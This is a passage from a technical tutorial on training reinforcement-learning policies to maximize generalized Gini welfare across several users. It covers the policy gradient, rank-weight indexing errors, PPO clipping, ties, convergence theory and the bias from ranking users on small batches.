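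The probability of an episode is the product of the probability of its start, the probabilities of the environment's transitions and the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions. Only the last group depends on $\theta$. The gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla \log p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[G_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G_i$ is user $i$'s return in the episode. Nothing in this expression requires a model of the environment. Two changes reduce its variance and leave its expected value alone: dropping the rewards that came before action $a_t$, which the action cannot have influenced, and subtracting the policy's average return from state $s_t$. What then multiplies each term is the advantage $A_i(s_t, a_t)$.

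The weights $g_i$ are the same for every state and action, so they can move inside the expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{GGF}_w(J(\theta)) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \Big(\sum_{i} g_i A_i(s_t,a_t)\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient that uses the *combined advantage* $\sum_i g_i A_i$ as its advantage. Most implementations omit the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same formula for any smooth concave function of the returns, with that function's partial derivatives as the weights.

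Suppose the expected returns are (6, 2, 4) and some action has advantages (+1, −1, +0.5). The combined advantage is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.15,$$

so training makes the action less likely. The mean advantage is about +0.17, and training on the average return would make the action more likely. If the first two users changed places and the returns were (2, 6, 4), the weights would be (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the same action would have a combined advantage of +0.45.

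### Why the ranking comes from the start of the episode

The weights come from the users' expected returns over whole episodes, not from their expected returns from the current state. The earlier example of dynamic inconsistency shows the difference. The first state gives (6, 0), and the second offers (0, 6) or (3, 3). With rank weights (2/3, 1/3), the best plan from the first state is to take (0, 6) in the second.

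If the current policy chooses each option half the time, its expected returns from the start are (7.5, 4.5), so the second user is worse off and $g$ = (1/3, 2/3). In the second state, the average future return is (1.5, 4.5), and the advantage of choosing (0, 6) is (−1.5, +1.5). The combined advantage is +0.5, so training moves the policy towards the best plan. A program that ranked the users by their future returns in the second state would treat the first user as worse off, use the weights (2/3, 1/3) and get a combined advantage of −0.5, which would train the policy to choose (3, 3) instead.

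### The training loop

Siddique and colleagues built this gradient into two widely used algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). A2C collects a short stretch of experience, takes one gradient step on it and discards it. PPO takes several steps on the same experience and limits how far the policy can move. Each update in the fair versions, GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO, runs as follows.

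1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions and reward vectors. Whenever an episode begins, add its first state to a store of start states.
2. Compute one advantage per user for every recorded step. The simplest estimate is $\hat A = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, where $\hat V$ is the critic's vector of predictions. In practice both algorithms use rewards from more than one step.
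3. Average the critic's predictions over the stored start states. The result $\hat J$ has one expected return per user.
4. Rank the users by $\hat J$ and give each the weight of their rank.
5. Adjust the policy to increase the average of $\big(\sum_i g_i \hat A_i\big) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in GGF-A2C, or PPO's clipped version of it in GGF-PPO.
6. Train each output of the critic towards the return that its user received.

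Step 3 relies on the critic because one update seldom contains a whole episode. An episode of the wildlife problem lasted 3,650 steps, but GGF-PPO used 128 steps per update from each running copy of the environment, and GGF-A2C used 30. The ranking of users can therefore be no more accurate than the critic's estimates. Early in training, those estimates are close to arbitrary, so the ranking is too.

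The estimate used for the ranking has to match the objective. In the pseudocode of Zimmer and colleagues, the running estimate of $J$ is reset to zero at the start of each episode and updated during it. If it tracks only the current episode's rewards, the weights depend on chance variation in those rewards, which would be averaged out if welfare were computed from expected returns.

In step 5, both $g$ and $\hat A$ must be held constant during differentiation. For $g$ this loses nothing, since small changes in the returns do not change the weights. A more serious mistake would be to use automatic differentiation to increase $\mathrm{GGF}_w(\hat J)$ directly. Because $\hat J$ is an output of the critic, this would change the critic's parameters, raising the predictions without improving the policy's behaviour.

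Step 6 uses no rank weights. A critic fitted mainly to the user who is currently worst off would make poor predictions for the other users, and the program needs those predictions to detect when the order changes.

### Weights on the wrong users

A sorting routine typically returns the *sorting order*, a list of users from worst off to best off. For (6, 2, 4), the sorting order is (2, 3, 1), while the users' ranks are (3, 1, 2). Each list is the inverse of the other, and the ranks determine which weight each user gets, so using the sorting order in their place is an easy indexing error to make in step 4.

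```
order = argsort(J)     # users from worst to best: 2, 3, 1
g[order] = w           # right: (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)
g = w[order]           # wrong: (0.3, 0.2, 0.5)
```

The wrong line gives the worst-off user the smallest weight. The action with advantages (+1, −1, +0.5) then has a combined advantage of +0.35 instead of −0.15, so training makes the action more likely. Zimmer and colleagues write the gradient as $w_\sigma$, "where σ is a permutation that sorts" the returns, and a programmer who takes this literally will write the wrong line.

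With two users, the error has no effect, because sorting either leaves both in place or swaps them, and in both cases the sorting order and the ranks are the same list. The wildlife problem has only two species, so it would never expose the error. With three users, the two lists differ in two of the six possible orders. With sixteen, they agree in only about one order in 450,000, so the program is almost always wrong, but it runs without an error message.

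A one-line test catches the mistake by checking that the weighted sum $\sum_i g_i \hat J_i$ equals the GGF computed by sorting $\hat J$. Here the right weights give 3.4 and the wrong ones give 4.2. Since the GGF is the minimum over all reorderings, a wrong assignment never gives a lower value, and without ties it always gives a higher one. The test needs at least three users with distinct returns, in an order such as (6, 2, 4) for which the two lists differ.

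### Clipping before or after combining users

PPO compares the updated policy with the policy that collected the data. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the new probability of a recorded action to its old probability. For a single advantage $A$, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\, A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the stated range. Once a good action has become more than $1+\delta$ times as likely as before, the objective gives no reason to raise its probability further. The same applies to a bad action that has fallen below $1-\delta$.

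With several users the program can clip at two points. Siddique and colleagues substitute PPO's objective for each user's return separately and weight the results, so clipping comes first. Zimmer and colleagues compute the combined advantage and pass that to PPO, so clipping comes last. The two versions agree while $\rho$ is inside the range, which includes the first gradient step after new data, and they also agree whenever an action is good for all users or bad for all. They differ when users disagree about an action and the policy has already moved a long way. For the action with advantages (+1, −1, +0.5), weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and $\delta = 0.2$, the slopes of the objective with respect to $\rho$ are these:

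| Ratio $\rho$ | Combine users, then clip | Clip each user, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| above 1.2 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

When the probability ratio is below 0.8, clipping last makes the gradient zero. Clipping first removes only the gradient from the second user, for whom the action is bad, so the other two users' terms raise the action's probability again. Above 1.2, clipping first removes the first and third users' gradients, and the second user's term lowers the probability with its full weight. Clipping first therefore keeps the policy closer to its old behaviour wherever users' interests conflict. Its objective is also never higher than that of clipping last, since a weighted sum of minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the weighted sums.

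Neither paper compares the two versions, so there is no experimental reason to prefer one. Clipping last is easier to implement, because only the advantage passed to an existing PPO program has to change.

Many PPO programs divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Doing this separately for each user before combining the advantages changes the users' relative weights. If one user's advantages vary ten times as much as another's, the first user loses nine-tenths of their weight relative to the second. Rescaling the combined advantage instead preserves the relative weights, because it multiplies every user's contribution by the same number.

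### What happens at ties

When two users tie, more than one reordering of the rank weights attains the minimum. Each of these reorderings is a valid subgradient, and so is any weighted average of them. At (4, 4, 2), the third user has weight 0.5 and the other two can have (0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.3) or anything in between, such as (0.25, 0.25). When all users tie, the valid subgradients form the whole *permutahedron*, the set of all weighted averages of the reorderings. A sorting routine returns one corner of this set, often the one that favours whoever comes first in the list.

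Exact ties are rare in floating-point arithmetic, but a GGF pushes the policy towards them because it rewards equality wherever equality requires little loss of total return. Suppose the earlier lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) now gives (10, 0) with probability $p$. Its expected returns are $(10p,\, 10 - 10p)$, and with rank weights (2/3, 1/3) its score peaks at 5 when $p = 1/2$. The slope of the score with respect to $p$ is 10/3 below one half and −10/3 above it, so the slope does not shrink in magnitude near the peak.

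Gradient ascent with a fixed step size of 0.03 moves $p$ by 0.1 every time. Starting from 0.45, $p$ alternates between 0.55 and 0.45 indefinitely, and the score stays at 4.83. The size of the gradient can't be used to test whether training has finished either. At $p = 1/2$, the mixture (1/2, 1/2) gives a slope of zero, which proves that the point is optimal, but sorting never returns that mixture.

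Shrinking the steps fixes this. With step sizes 0.03, 0.03/2, 0.03/3 and so on, a run that starts at 0.42 goes through 0.52, 0.47, 0.503, 0.478 and 0.498. After each crossing, the distance to the peak is at most the length of the step that crossed it. But the steps must not shrink too fast. If each step size is half the previous one, $p$ can travel no more than 0.2 in total, so a run that starts at 0.1 never gets past 0.3.

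Averaging also works, since the mean of 0.45 and 0.55 is 0.5. With neural networks, however, averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. A safe substitute is to keep several recent policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode. The expected returns are then the average of the policies' expected returns. In the example, (4.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 4.5) average to (5, 5). Because the GGF is concave, the mixture's GGF score is at least the average of its members' scores, for any networks.

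Siddique and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm and problem. For wildlife, they used 0.00005 for GGF-PPO and 0.001 for ordinary PPO, a twentyfold difference, as one would expect if smaller steps help near a kink. But in the traffic problem, both used 0.0005. Noise in the estimated returns causes extra swaps in the sorted order near a tie. Replacing the sort with a smooth function removes the jump in the gradient but slightly changes the objective.

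### Concavity and what theory guarantees

Maximizing a GGF over policies is a convex optimization problem in the visit frequencies but not in a network's parameters, because each user's return is in general not a concave function of the parameters, as Bai and colleagues point out. Siddique and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues both call the problem convex, which is correct only for the visit frequencies.

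The score of the two-lottery policy is already non-concave if a network output $\theta$ sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is 3.39 at $\theta = -4$ and 5 at $\theta = 0$, so a concave function would have to score at least 4.20 at $\theta = -2$, but the score there is 3.73. In this example the only peak is still at the best policy. In larger problems, gradient ascent on a non-concave score can stall at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best.

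Zimmer and colleagues give a convergence theorem for a setting with several agents, where each agent has its own policy and a partial view of the environment, and each user's return depends on one agent. As the batch size grows without limit, the gap between the current score and the best score shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates, until it reaches a radius proportional to the errors that remain in the estimates of $J$ and of the advantages, plus an error from ignoring how agents affect one another's users. This last error is zero when there is only one policy.

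The main assumptions are that

- the welfare function is concave, never decreases when a return rises, and has a gradient that changes gradually (is *Lipschitz*);
- every user's expected return is concave in the policy's parameters, with a Lipschitz gradient;
- the estimated advantages, the gradients of the log-probabilities and the variance of the gradient estimate are all bounded;
- the learning rate is small enough, given the curvature of the returns.

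For neural networks, the paper assumes that the returns are concave in a region around the initial parameters rather than everywhere, and it claims convergence only to a local optimum.

A GGF violates the first assumption. The paper infers gradual change from the gradient being bounded, but a bounded gradient can still jump, as the GGF's slopes do at ties even though they always lie between 0 and 1. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that subgradients would also have to satisfy Lipschitz inequalities. The theorem's conclusion fails for the lottery policy. With $p$ itself as the parameter, the returns have no curvature, so the theorem allows any fixed learning rate, and with exact estimates the radius is zero. By the theorem, training should therefore reach a score of 5, but it alternates forever at 4.83.

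The proof wrongly uses the concavity of the welfare function to derive a lower bound on the gain from an update, when concavity gives an upper bound. In the move from $p = 0.45$ to 0.55, the supposed minimum gain is 1/3, but the actual gain is zero. If the welfare function is smooth, a learning rate that also accounts for its curvature repairs the argument, but no fixed learning rate repairs it for a GGF.

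According to the same appendix, the GGF does have one advantage. The theorem assumes a bound on the error in the estimated returns, but the GGF's weights depend only on the order of the estimates. For example, estimates of (9, 1, 3) give exactly the right weights when the true returns are (6, 2, 4), because both have the same order.

Instead of concavity in the parameters, Bai and colleagues assume that every direction in parameter space changes the policy's action probabilities appreciably (formally, that the policy's Fisher information matrix is bounded away from singularity), and that the policy class can represent good updates up to some error. The average score over training then comes within $\epsilon$ of the best score, apart from a term for the representation error, after on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ episodes. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance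 $\epsilon$ requires four times as many episodes instead of sixteen.

Both results again require Lipschitz slopes. α-fairness meets this condition as long as every return stays above some positive level, but a GGF does not. While the ranking of returns stays the same, GGF training is an ordinary policy gradient on a fixed weighted sum of rewards, so the guarantees for that problem apply. None of these theorems covers training that passes through a tie, and GGF training tends to end up at ties.

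### Weight concentration with many users

A weighting rule that looks moderate with two users can be extreme with sixteen. The halving weights of Siddique and colleagues are (2/3, 1/3) for the two species, but for the sixteen computers in their data-centre problem, the same rule gives the four worst-off about 94% of the weight and the best-off about 0.0015%.

| Rank weights | Worst-off user | Four worst-off together | Best-off user |
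|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, 4 users | 53% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Halving, 16 users | 50% | 94% | 0.0015% |
| Ordinary Gini, 16 users | 12% | 44% | 0.39% |
| Equal, 16 users | 6.25% | 25% | 6.25% |

These proportions carry over to the combined advantage. Under halving weights, an action that gives one unit to each of the four worst-off computers and takes fourteen from each of the other twelve has a positive combined advantage of about 0.06, even though it lowers the total by 164 units. Training would encourage this action as long as the order of the computers stayed the same.

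Concentrating the weights also makes the gradient noisier. If the errors in the sixteen users' estimated advantages are independent and equally large, the variance of the combined advantage is the variance of one estimate times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/16 for equal weights, about 1/12 for the Gini weights and 1/3 for halving weights. With halving weights, the combined advantage is therefore as noisy as an equally weighted average of three users' estimates.

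## Errors from ranking with small batches

The policy gradient gives each user the weight for their true rank, but a training program can rank users only by estimated returns. A *plug-in estimate* is a GGF computed from estimated average returns as if they were exact. If every user is present but their returns are noisy, the plug-in score is too low on average. If the utilities are exact but a batch contains only some of the users, the score is too high on average. Both errors move weight from the worst-off users to the others. The errors in the score can therefore cancel, leaving an accurate score with the wrong weights.

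### Noisy returns lower the score

Let $\hat J$ be the average return vector over $n$ episodes, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat J] = J$. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GGF}_w(\hat J)] \le \mathrm{GGF}_w(J).$$

With $n = 1$, the left side is the expected welfare, and as $n$ grows, it approaches the welfare of expected returns. For the even lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10), adding episodes to a batch has the same effect as adding rounds to an episode. With rank weights (2/3, 1/3), the average plug-in score rises from 3.33 towards the true value of 5. Scores from single episodes would therefore rank the steady (4, 4) above the lottery even when the goal is the welfare of expected returns.

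With two users, the size of the error has a simple formula. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, and the larger is half their sum plus half that difference. If the weights sum to one, then

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} - \frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}\,|v_1 - v_2|.$$

Noise doesn't bias the first term, but it inflates the second, because errors in either direction make two equal returns look unequal. If the true gap is zero and the estimated gap is roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, the estimated gap's average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$.

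Suppose that each user's return has a standard deviation of 10, that the two users' returns are independent, and that the batch has 100 episodes. Each average then has a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between them has one of $\sqrt 2$. With weights (2/3, 1/3), the bias at a true tie is −1.13/6, or about −0.19. It shrinks quickly as the true gap grows:

| True gap | Average error in the score | Chance of the wrong order | Average weight on the worse-off user |
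|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | – | – |
| 1 | −0.07 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 8% | 0.64 |
| 5 | −0.00002 | 0.02% | 0.67 |

At a tie, halving the error takes four times as many episodes. The bias also depends on how the users' returns are correlated. At a tie, it is −0.06 if the correlation is 0.9 and −0.27 if one user's gain is always the other's loss.

With more users and steeper weights, the bias can be much larger. If sixteen users have equal true returns and independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the bias is about −0.53 with ordinary Gini weights and −1.40 with halving weights. With this many users, the lowest estimate is almost always well below the true return, and halving weights put half of the score on it.

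The bias affects evaluation as well as training because it is largest for policies that equalize returns. In the two-user setting, a policy with expected returns (5, 5) has a true score of 5 but an average plug-in score of 4.81. A policy with expected returns (3.2, 8.2) has a true score and an average plug-in score of about 4.87, so the worse policy scores higher on average. A fair comparison therefore needs enough test episodes to make the standard deviation of the gap between the users' average returns small relative to the difference in the policies' scores.

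### The wrong order flattens the weights

A gradient step uses the weights rather than the score. With a true gap of 1, the table gives a 24% chance of ranking the two users in the wrong order, so the worse-off user gets weight 2/3 in 76% of batches and 1/3 in the rest. That user's average weight is therefore 0.59 instead of the intended 0.67, and the policy follows, on average, the gradient of a less egalitarian objective.

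Ranking errors can change where training stops. Suppose the policy can always raise the worse-off user's expected return by 1 by lowering the other user's by 1.7. With the correct weights of 2/3 for the worse-off user and 1/3 for the other, each such change raises welfare by 2/3 − 1.7/3 = 0.1, so the best policy closes the gap between the users' expected returns. With weights estimated from 100 separate episodes, the average gain turns negative once the gap falls below about 1.7, so the policy settles near that gap. With 400 episodes, it settles near a gap of 0.9.

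More episodes narrow the range of gaps in which the order is unreliable, but do not eliminate it. A gap of 0.5 estimated from 400 episodes has the same 24% chance of a wrong order as a gap of 1 estimated from 100. Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 540 episodes for a gap of 1 and about 54,000 for a gap of 0.1. A wrong order has little effect on the score when the gap is small, because swapping the weights changes the weighted sum by $(w_1 - w_2)$ times the gap, which is 0.03 for a gap of 0.1.

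### Ranking and gradient from the same episodes

Using the same episodes for both the ranking and the gradient introduces a further bias. When a user does well in an episode, that user appears better off in the ranking, which lowers the weight on the reward that the gradient should reinforce.

If the same lottery gives (10, 0) with probability $p = 0.3$, the expected returns are (3, 7). The first user is worse off, and the score rises by 3.33 per unit of $p$, so training should raise $p$. But if training ranks the users by a single episode and uses that same episode for the gradient, the return of 10 always gets weight 1/3, because whichever user receives it looks better off. Both actions then have a weighted return of 3.33, so the average gradient is zero. This is the correct gradient for expected welfare, which is 3.33 at every $p$, but not for welfare of expected returns.

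Subtracting the policy's average return makes the problem worse. The advantages of the two actions are (7, −7) and (−3, 3). With the weights from their own episodes, the combined advantages are −2.33 and −1, so training lowers $p$ when it should raise it. Subtracting an average normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but this is guaranteed only when the weights do not depend on the sampled action.

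The table gives the average estimated slope with respect to $p$ for three batch sizes. The true slope is 3.33.

| Episodes used for ranking | Same episodes, returns | Same episodes, advantages | Separate episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 25 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.22 |

Ranking users on separate episodes leaves only the flattening, and the slope has the right sign even when the ranking comes from one episode. By 25 episodes, the three methods nearly agree, so the bias from reusing episodes matters mainly when batches are very small or users are nearly tied.

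### What each remedy costs

Bai and colleagues estimate the slopes of the welfare function from one batch of $N_2$ episodes and the gradient from a separate batch of $N_1$. This removes the dependence between the two estimates but requires extra episodes. Another option is to weight each episode's gradient with a ranking computed from all the other episodes in the batch. This removes the same dependence without extra data, as long as the episodes are independent, but neither method removes the flattening.

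For welfare functions whose slopes change gradually, Bai and colleagues prove that the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_2}$. Their formula gives large sufficient batch sizes. With four users, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of 500 steps, returns can reach about 100, and the formula gives about 8,900 episodes per update as enough to place the estimated return vector within a distance of 5 of the true one with 95% probability.

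The same paper tests batch size in two simulations with four users. In one, a wireless scheduler decides which user gets the channel, and in the other, a server decides which of four queues to serve. Both batches contained $N$ episodes, where $N$ was 1, 4, 16 or 64, with ten runs per setting. With one episode, training did not converge to a good policy in either simulation. In the wireless problem, four episodes were enough for training to begin converging, and larger batches sped up convergence in both simulations. However, $N$ changed both batches at once, so the experiment cannot separate errors in the slopes from ordinary gradient noise. The objectives were also smooth, a sum of logarithms in one case and a negative sum of reciprocals in the other, so neither had the jumps in slope that a GGF has.

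The paper's total of $1/\epsilon^4$ episodes is less well supported than its bias rate. The paper specifies $1/\epsilon$ updates with $1/\epsilon$ episodes in each of the two batches, which gives a total on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. Such small batches would also leave a bias of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is larger than $\epsilon$. In bandit problems, a bad early estimate can stop an algorithm from collecting the data that would correct it, and forced exploration keeps the estimates improving.

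A program can rank users with data from many updates instead of one. Suppose it collects four episodes per update and moves a running average of each user's return 5% of the way towards each new batch mean. With a fixed policy, the running average is about as precise as a mean of 156 episodes. But if training raises a user's return by 0.1 per update, the running average trails the true value by about 1.9, so it can keep two users in the old order well after their true order has reversed. The program should also rank the users before adding the new episodes, so that the ranking is independent of those episodes.

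GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO instead average the critic's predictions over start states. These predictions also draw on many updates, but their errors can be systematic. If the critic always overestimates one user's return, averaging over more start states does not correct the resulting error in the ranking. Ranking users by their actual returns over complete episodes can reveal this error.

*Multilevel Monte Carlo.* Ganesh and Aggarwal reach the accuracy of a large batch while usually drawing a small one. For each update, the program draws a random level $Q$, which equals $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$, and runs $2^Q$ episodes. Write $g(m)$ for the slopes estimated from the first $m$ of them. The estimate is then

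$$g(1) + 2^Q\big[g(2^Q) - g(2^{Q-1})\big].$$

If $2^Q$ exceeds a limit $B_{\max}$, the program runs one episode and uses $g(1)$ alone. The factor $2^Q$ cancels the probability of each level, so if $B_{\max}$ is a power of two, all terms except $g(B_{\max})$ cancel on average. Each level adds an average of one episode. With a limit of 1,024, the estimate therefore has the same bias as a 1,024-episode batch but uses only about ten episodes on average.

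For welfare functions with gradually changing slopes, the paper proves that the variance of this estimate grows only with the logarithm of $B_{\max}$, which is why its method needs a total of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes. If the slopes are themselves smooth, as with α-fairness when returns stay above a positive level, the largest part of the plug-in bias cancels, so the bias of an ordinary batch of $B$ episodes falls as $1/B$ instead of $1/\sqrt B$. The simpler method then needs the same $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes. These results are theoretical.

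The variance guarantee does not hold for a GGF, because its weights jump when the users' order changes. With weights (2/3, 1/3), each weight in the correction term either stays the same or changes by 1/3, and the estimate multiplies this change by $2^Q$. If the second half of a 1,024-episode batch reverses the order, the correction has a magnitude of about 341. For two tied users with normally distributed returns, the order after $2^Q$ episodes differs from the order after half of them a quarter of the time, at every level. The standard deviation of an estimated weight is then about 7.5 when batches are limited to 1,024 episodes, and it grows with the square root of the limit. Smoothing the sort would restore a variance guarantee but would not remove the plug-in bias.

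Multilevel estimation works better for the welfare score than for the weights because the score is continuous. When two nearly equal values swap ranks, the score changes only slightly, so the differences between levels shrink as the batches grow. The method can therefore reduce the bias in a reported score even where it would make the weights too noisy for training.

### Sampling only some of the users

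With four or sixteen users, every episode can include a reward for each user. When a reward aggregator serves thousands of people, a batch may include only a few of them, which causes sampling bias even if their utilities are known exactly.

Let four users have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let the objective be the minimum, which is 1. The six possible pairs have minimums 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 1.67. The worst-off user is the lower member in three of the six pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the best-off in none. The average over pairs is therefore exactly the score with weights (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0):

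$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac16 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 1.67.$$

The last weight is zero, so this objective is a limiting case of the GGF, as the minimum is. Training on pairs converges towards the optimum for these flatter weights, however many pairs it uses.

Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, derive such weights for a general procedure. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. Their method draws $s$ of $D$ training examples, keeps the $q$ with the largest losses and takes a gradient step on the average of those. In place of users with low utilities, it has examples with high losses. The example with the $j$-th largest loss has the effective weight

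$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{l=0}^{q-1} \frac{\binom{j-1}{l}\binom{D-j}{s-l-1}}{\binom{D}{s}},$$

where $l$ counts the worse examples in the same batch. With $D = 4$, $s = 2$ and $q = 1$, the formula gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0). Kawaguchi and Lu prove that the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of a subgradient of the objective with these weights. A program that reports its objective as "the worst example" while drawing batches of two is therefore optimizing a different, precisely known objective.

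In their work the flattening is deliberate, and they use $q$ to set the weights. By default, $q$ starts at the batch size, which is ordinary training, then drops to half the batch size when training accuracy reaches 80%, and in further steps to a sixteenth at 99.5%. This concentrates the weight on hard examples as training proceeds. They report consistently lower test errors than with ordinary batches, which is evidence about prediction accuracy but not about fairness between users.

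For other weights, one must first choose the weights to use within a batch. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard minibatch method that divides the full range of ranks into one equal bin per batch member and adds up the weight in each bin. For four users with halving weights (8/15, 4/15, 2/15, 1/15), batches of two get the weights (0.8, 0.2). Averaged over all pairs, the effective weights on the four users are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 then score 2.0, instead of 1.73 under the original weights. With batches of one, every user has the same effective weight, so the method trains on the plain average.

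*SOREL* (2024), a paper on the same kind of objective, states that no batch smaller than the full set gives an unbiased subgradient, because ranking the losses requires computing all of them. This holds for general weights, but ordinary Gini weights are an exception. For these, the program can draw two users with replacement, so that the same user can come up twice, and keep the lower utility. With four users, the probabilities that each rank supplies that utility, from worst-off to best-off, are (7/16, 5/16, 3/16, 1/16), which are exactly the Gini weights. Keeping the lowest of three draws gives a steeper set of weights. When such weights are acceptable, choosing them to match the sampling removes the bias without ranking the full set.

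### What supervised learning shows about batch size

Most research on this sampling bias comes from *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. The objectives studied there are closely related to the GGF. A *spectral risk measure* sorts the losses of the training examples and gives the largest losses the largest weights. This is the cost version of the GGF with examples in place of users, except that equal and zero weights are allowed. *Distributionally robust optimization* minimizes the weighted average loss under the worst example weights in a permitted set. If that set is the permutahedron, this is also the cost version of the GGF.

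Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study how far a batch objective can be from the full one. One of their objectives is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. For independently drawn batches of $n$, the average batch value is never above the true value, and it falls short by at most a constant times

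$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha n}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible losses. In terms of utilities, "falling short" means that the welfare score is too high. When the sorted losses have no sudden jumps, the bias falls as $1/n$. Neither bound depends on the size of the training set, so the number of examples that a batch needs does not grow with the data.

The CVaR bounds extend to other objectives that can be written as weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. The GGF has this structure when written with the sums $L_k$, because $L_k/D$ is $k/D$ times the average utility of the worst-off $k$ users. More weight on the very worst-off users means smaller levels $\alpha$, which require larger batches.

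Mehta and colleagues bound the same bias for batches of $m$ examples drawn without replacement from a training set of $n$. Their bound is proportional to $(n-m)/n$, so it is zero only when the batch is the full set. For a batch of 64 out of 1,000, it is still 94% of its largest possible value. If the objective is the average of the worst tenth of the losses, the other constants bring the bound to about 17 times the largest spread of losses within the training set. This is too loose to predict the error of a moderate batch. The bounds of Levy and colleagues are more informative for batches of that size.

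Levy and colleagues also measured how batch size affects training. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, using a mix of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones for one task and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for the other. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to come within 2% of the best training loss. The objective here penalizes reweightings by their squared distance from equal weights.

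| Batch size | ImageNet | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | not reached |
| 50 | 5 | 107 |
| 500 | 5 | 104 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 131 |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | not reached | not reached |
| Full data set | 180 | 1,680 |

Across the objectives tested, training on the full data set took 9 to 36 times as much computation as training with batches of 50 to 5,000. The bias was fairly small for batch sizes above 10, with one exception in the digits task. Multilevel Monte Carlo has the best theoretical guarantee of the methods tested and removed the lasting bias, but its higher variance made it slower. A moderate batch size with a well-chosen learning rate worked better in practice.

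Levy and colleagues also measured the bias in the batch objective. It agreed with their theory, but the best model for the batch objective was closer to the best model for the full objective than the bias suggested. A bias that is about the same for every model changes the reported score without changing which model is best. This finding applies only partly to policies, because the plug-in bias varies between them. It is largest where users tie, and a GGF pushes the policy towards ties.

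Batch sizes from supervised learning also do not carry over directly to policy training, because a batch of 50 examples contains 50 exact losses, while a batch of 50 episodes contains 50 noisy returns for each user. In supervised learning, one batch can also supply both the ranking and the gradient of the batch objective without further bias, because the model's parameters do not affect which examples are drawn. Reusing episodes gave the wrong sign in the lottery because a policy's parameters affect which episodes occur.

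Levy and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of multilevel estimation for CVaR, even though CVaR's weights jump. Their setting differs from the two-user case for a similar reason. A change in order moves only a small share of the total weight in a batch of many examples, but a third of it when there are two users, however many episodes there are.

### Keeping a full ranking cheaply

When the training set is fixed, the program can rank everybody by computing and sorting all $n$ losses. Mehta and colleagues note that an unbiased step needs this full ranking but only a few gradients. This saves only a modest amount of computation over a full-batch step, because computing the losses still requires a pass over the whole set.

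The paper's algorithm, LSVRG, avoids the full pass at most steps. It is a *variance reduction* method, which computes a full gradient occasionally and uses it to correct the approximate gradients in between. A separate setting controls how often it refreshes the sorted order. Each step needs a fixed number of loss and gradient evaluations, regardless of the training set's size, and a number of other operations that grows with the logarithm of that size. For convex losses with a penalty on large parameters, the paper reports *linear convergence*, meaning the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Ordinary minibatch training stops improving once its error falls to the level set by its bias. In the paper's experiments, LSVRG converged better than the biased methods.

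This remedy suits a reward aggregator trained on a fixed set of people's recorded ratings, because the program can recompute the same people's losses exactly. It works less well for a policy, which produces new episodes with new noise after each update, so an old ranking is both noisy and out of date. The proof also assumes convexity, which does not hold for neural network policies or most neural reward models.

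## Replacing the sort with a smooth function

The GGF's gradient jumps where users' utilities tie, because the rank weights are reassigned there. With a fixed step size, a policy can keep crossing the tie indefinitely. Smoothing replaces the GGF with a nearby function whose gradient changes continuously. Gradient ascent can then settle at a tie, and convergence theorems that require a Lipschitz gradient can apply. But training then optimizes a slightly different objective, which penalizes small differences between users less than the GGF does.

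### A penalty on uneven weights

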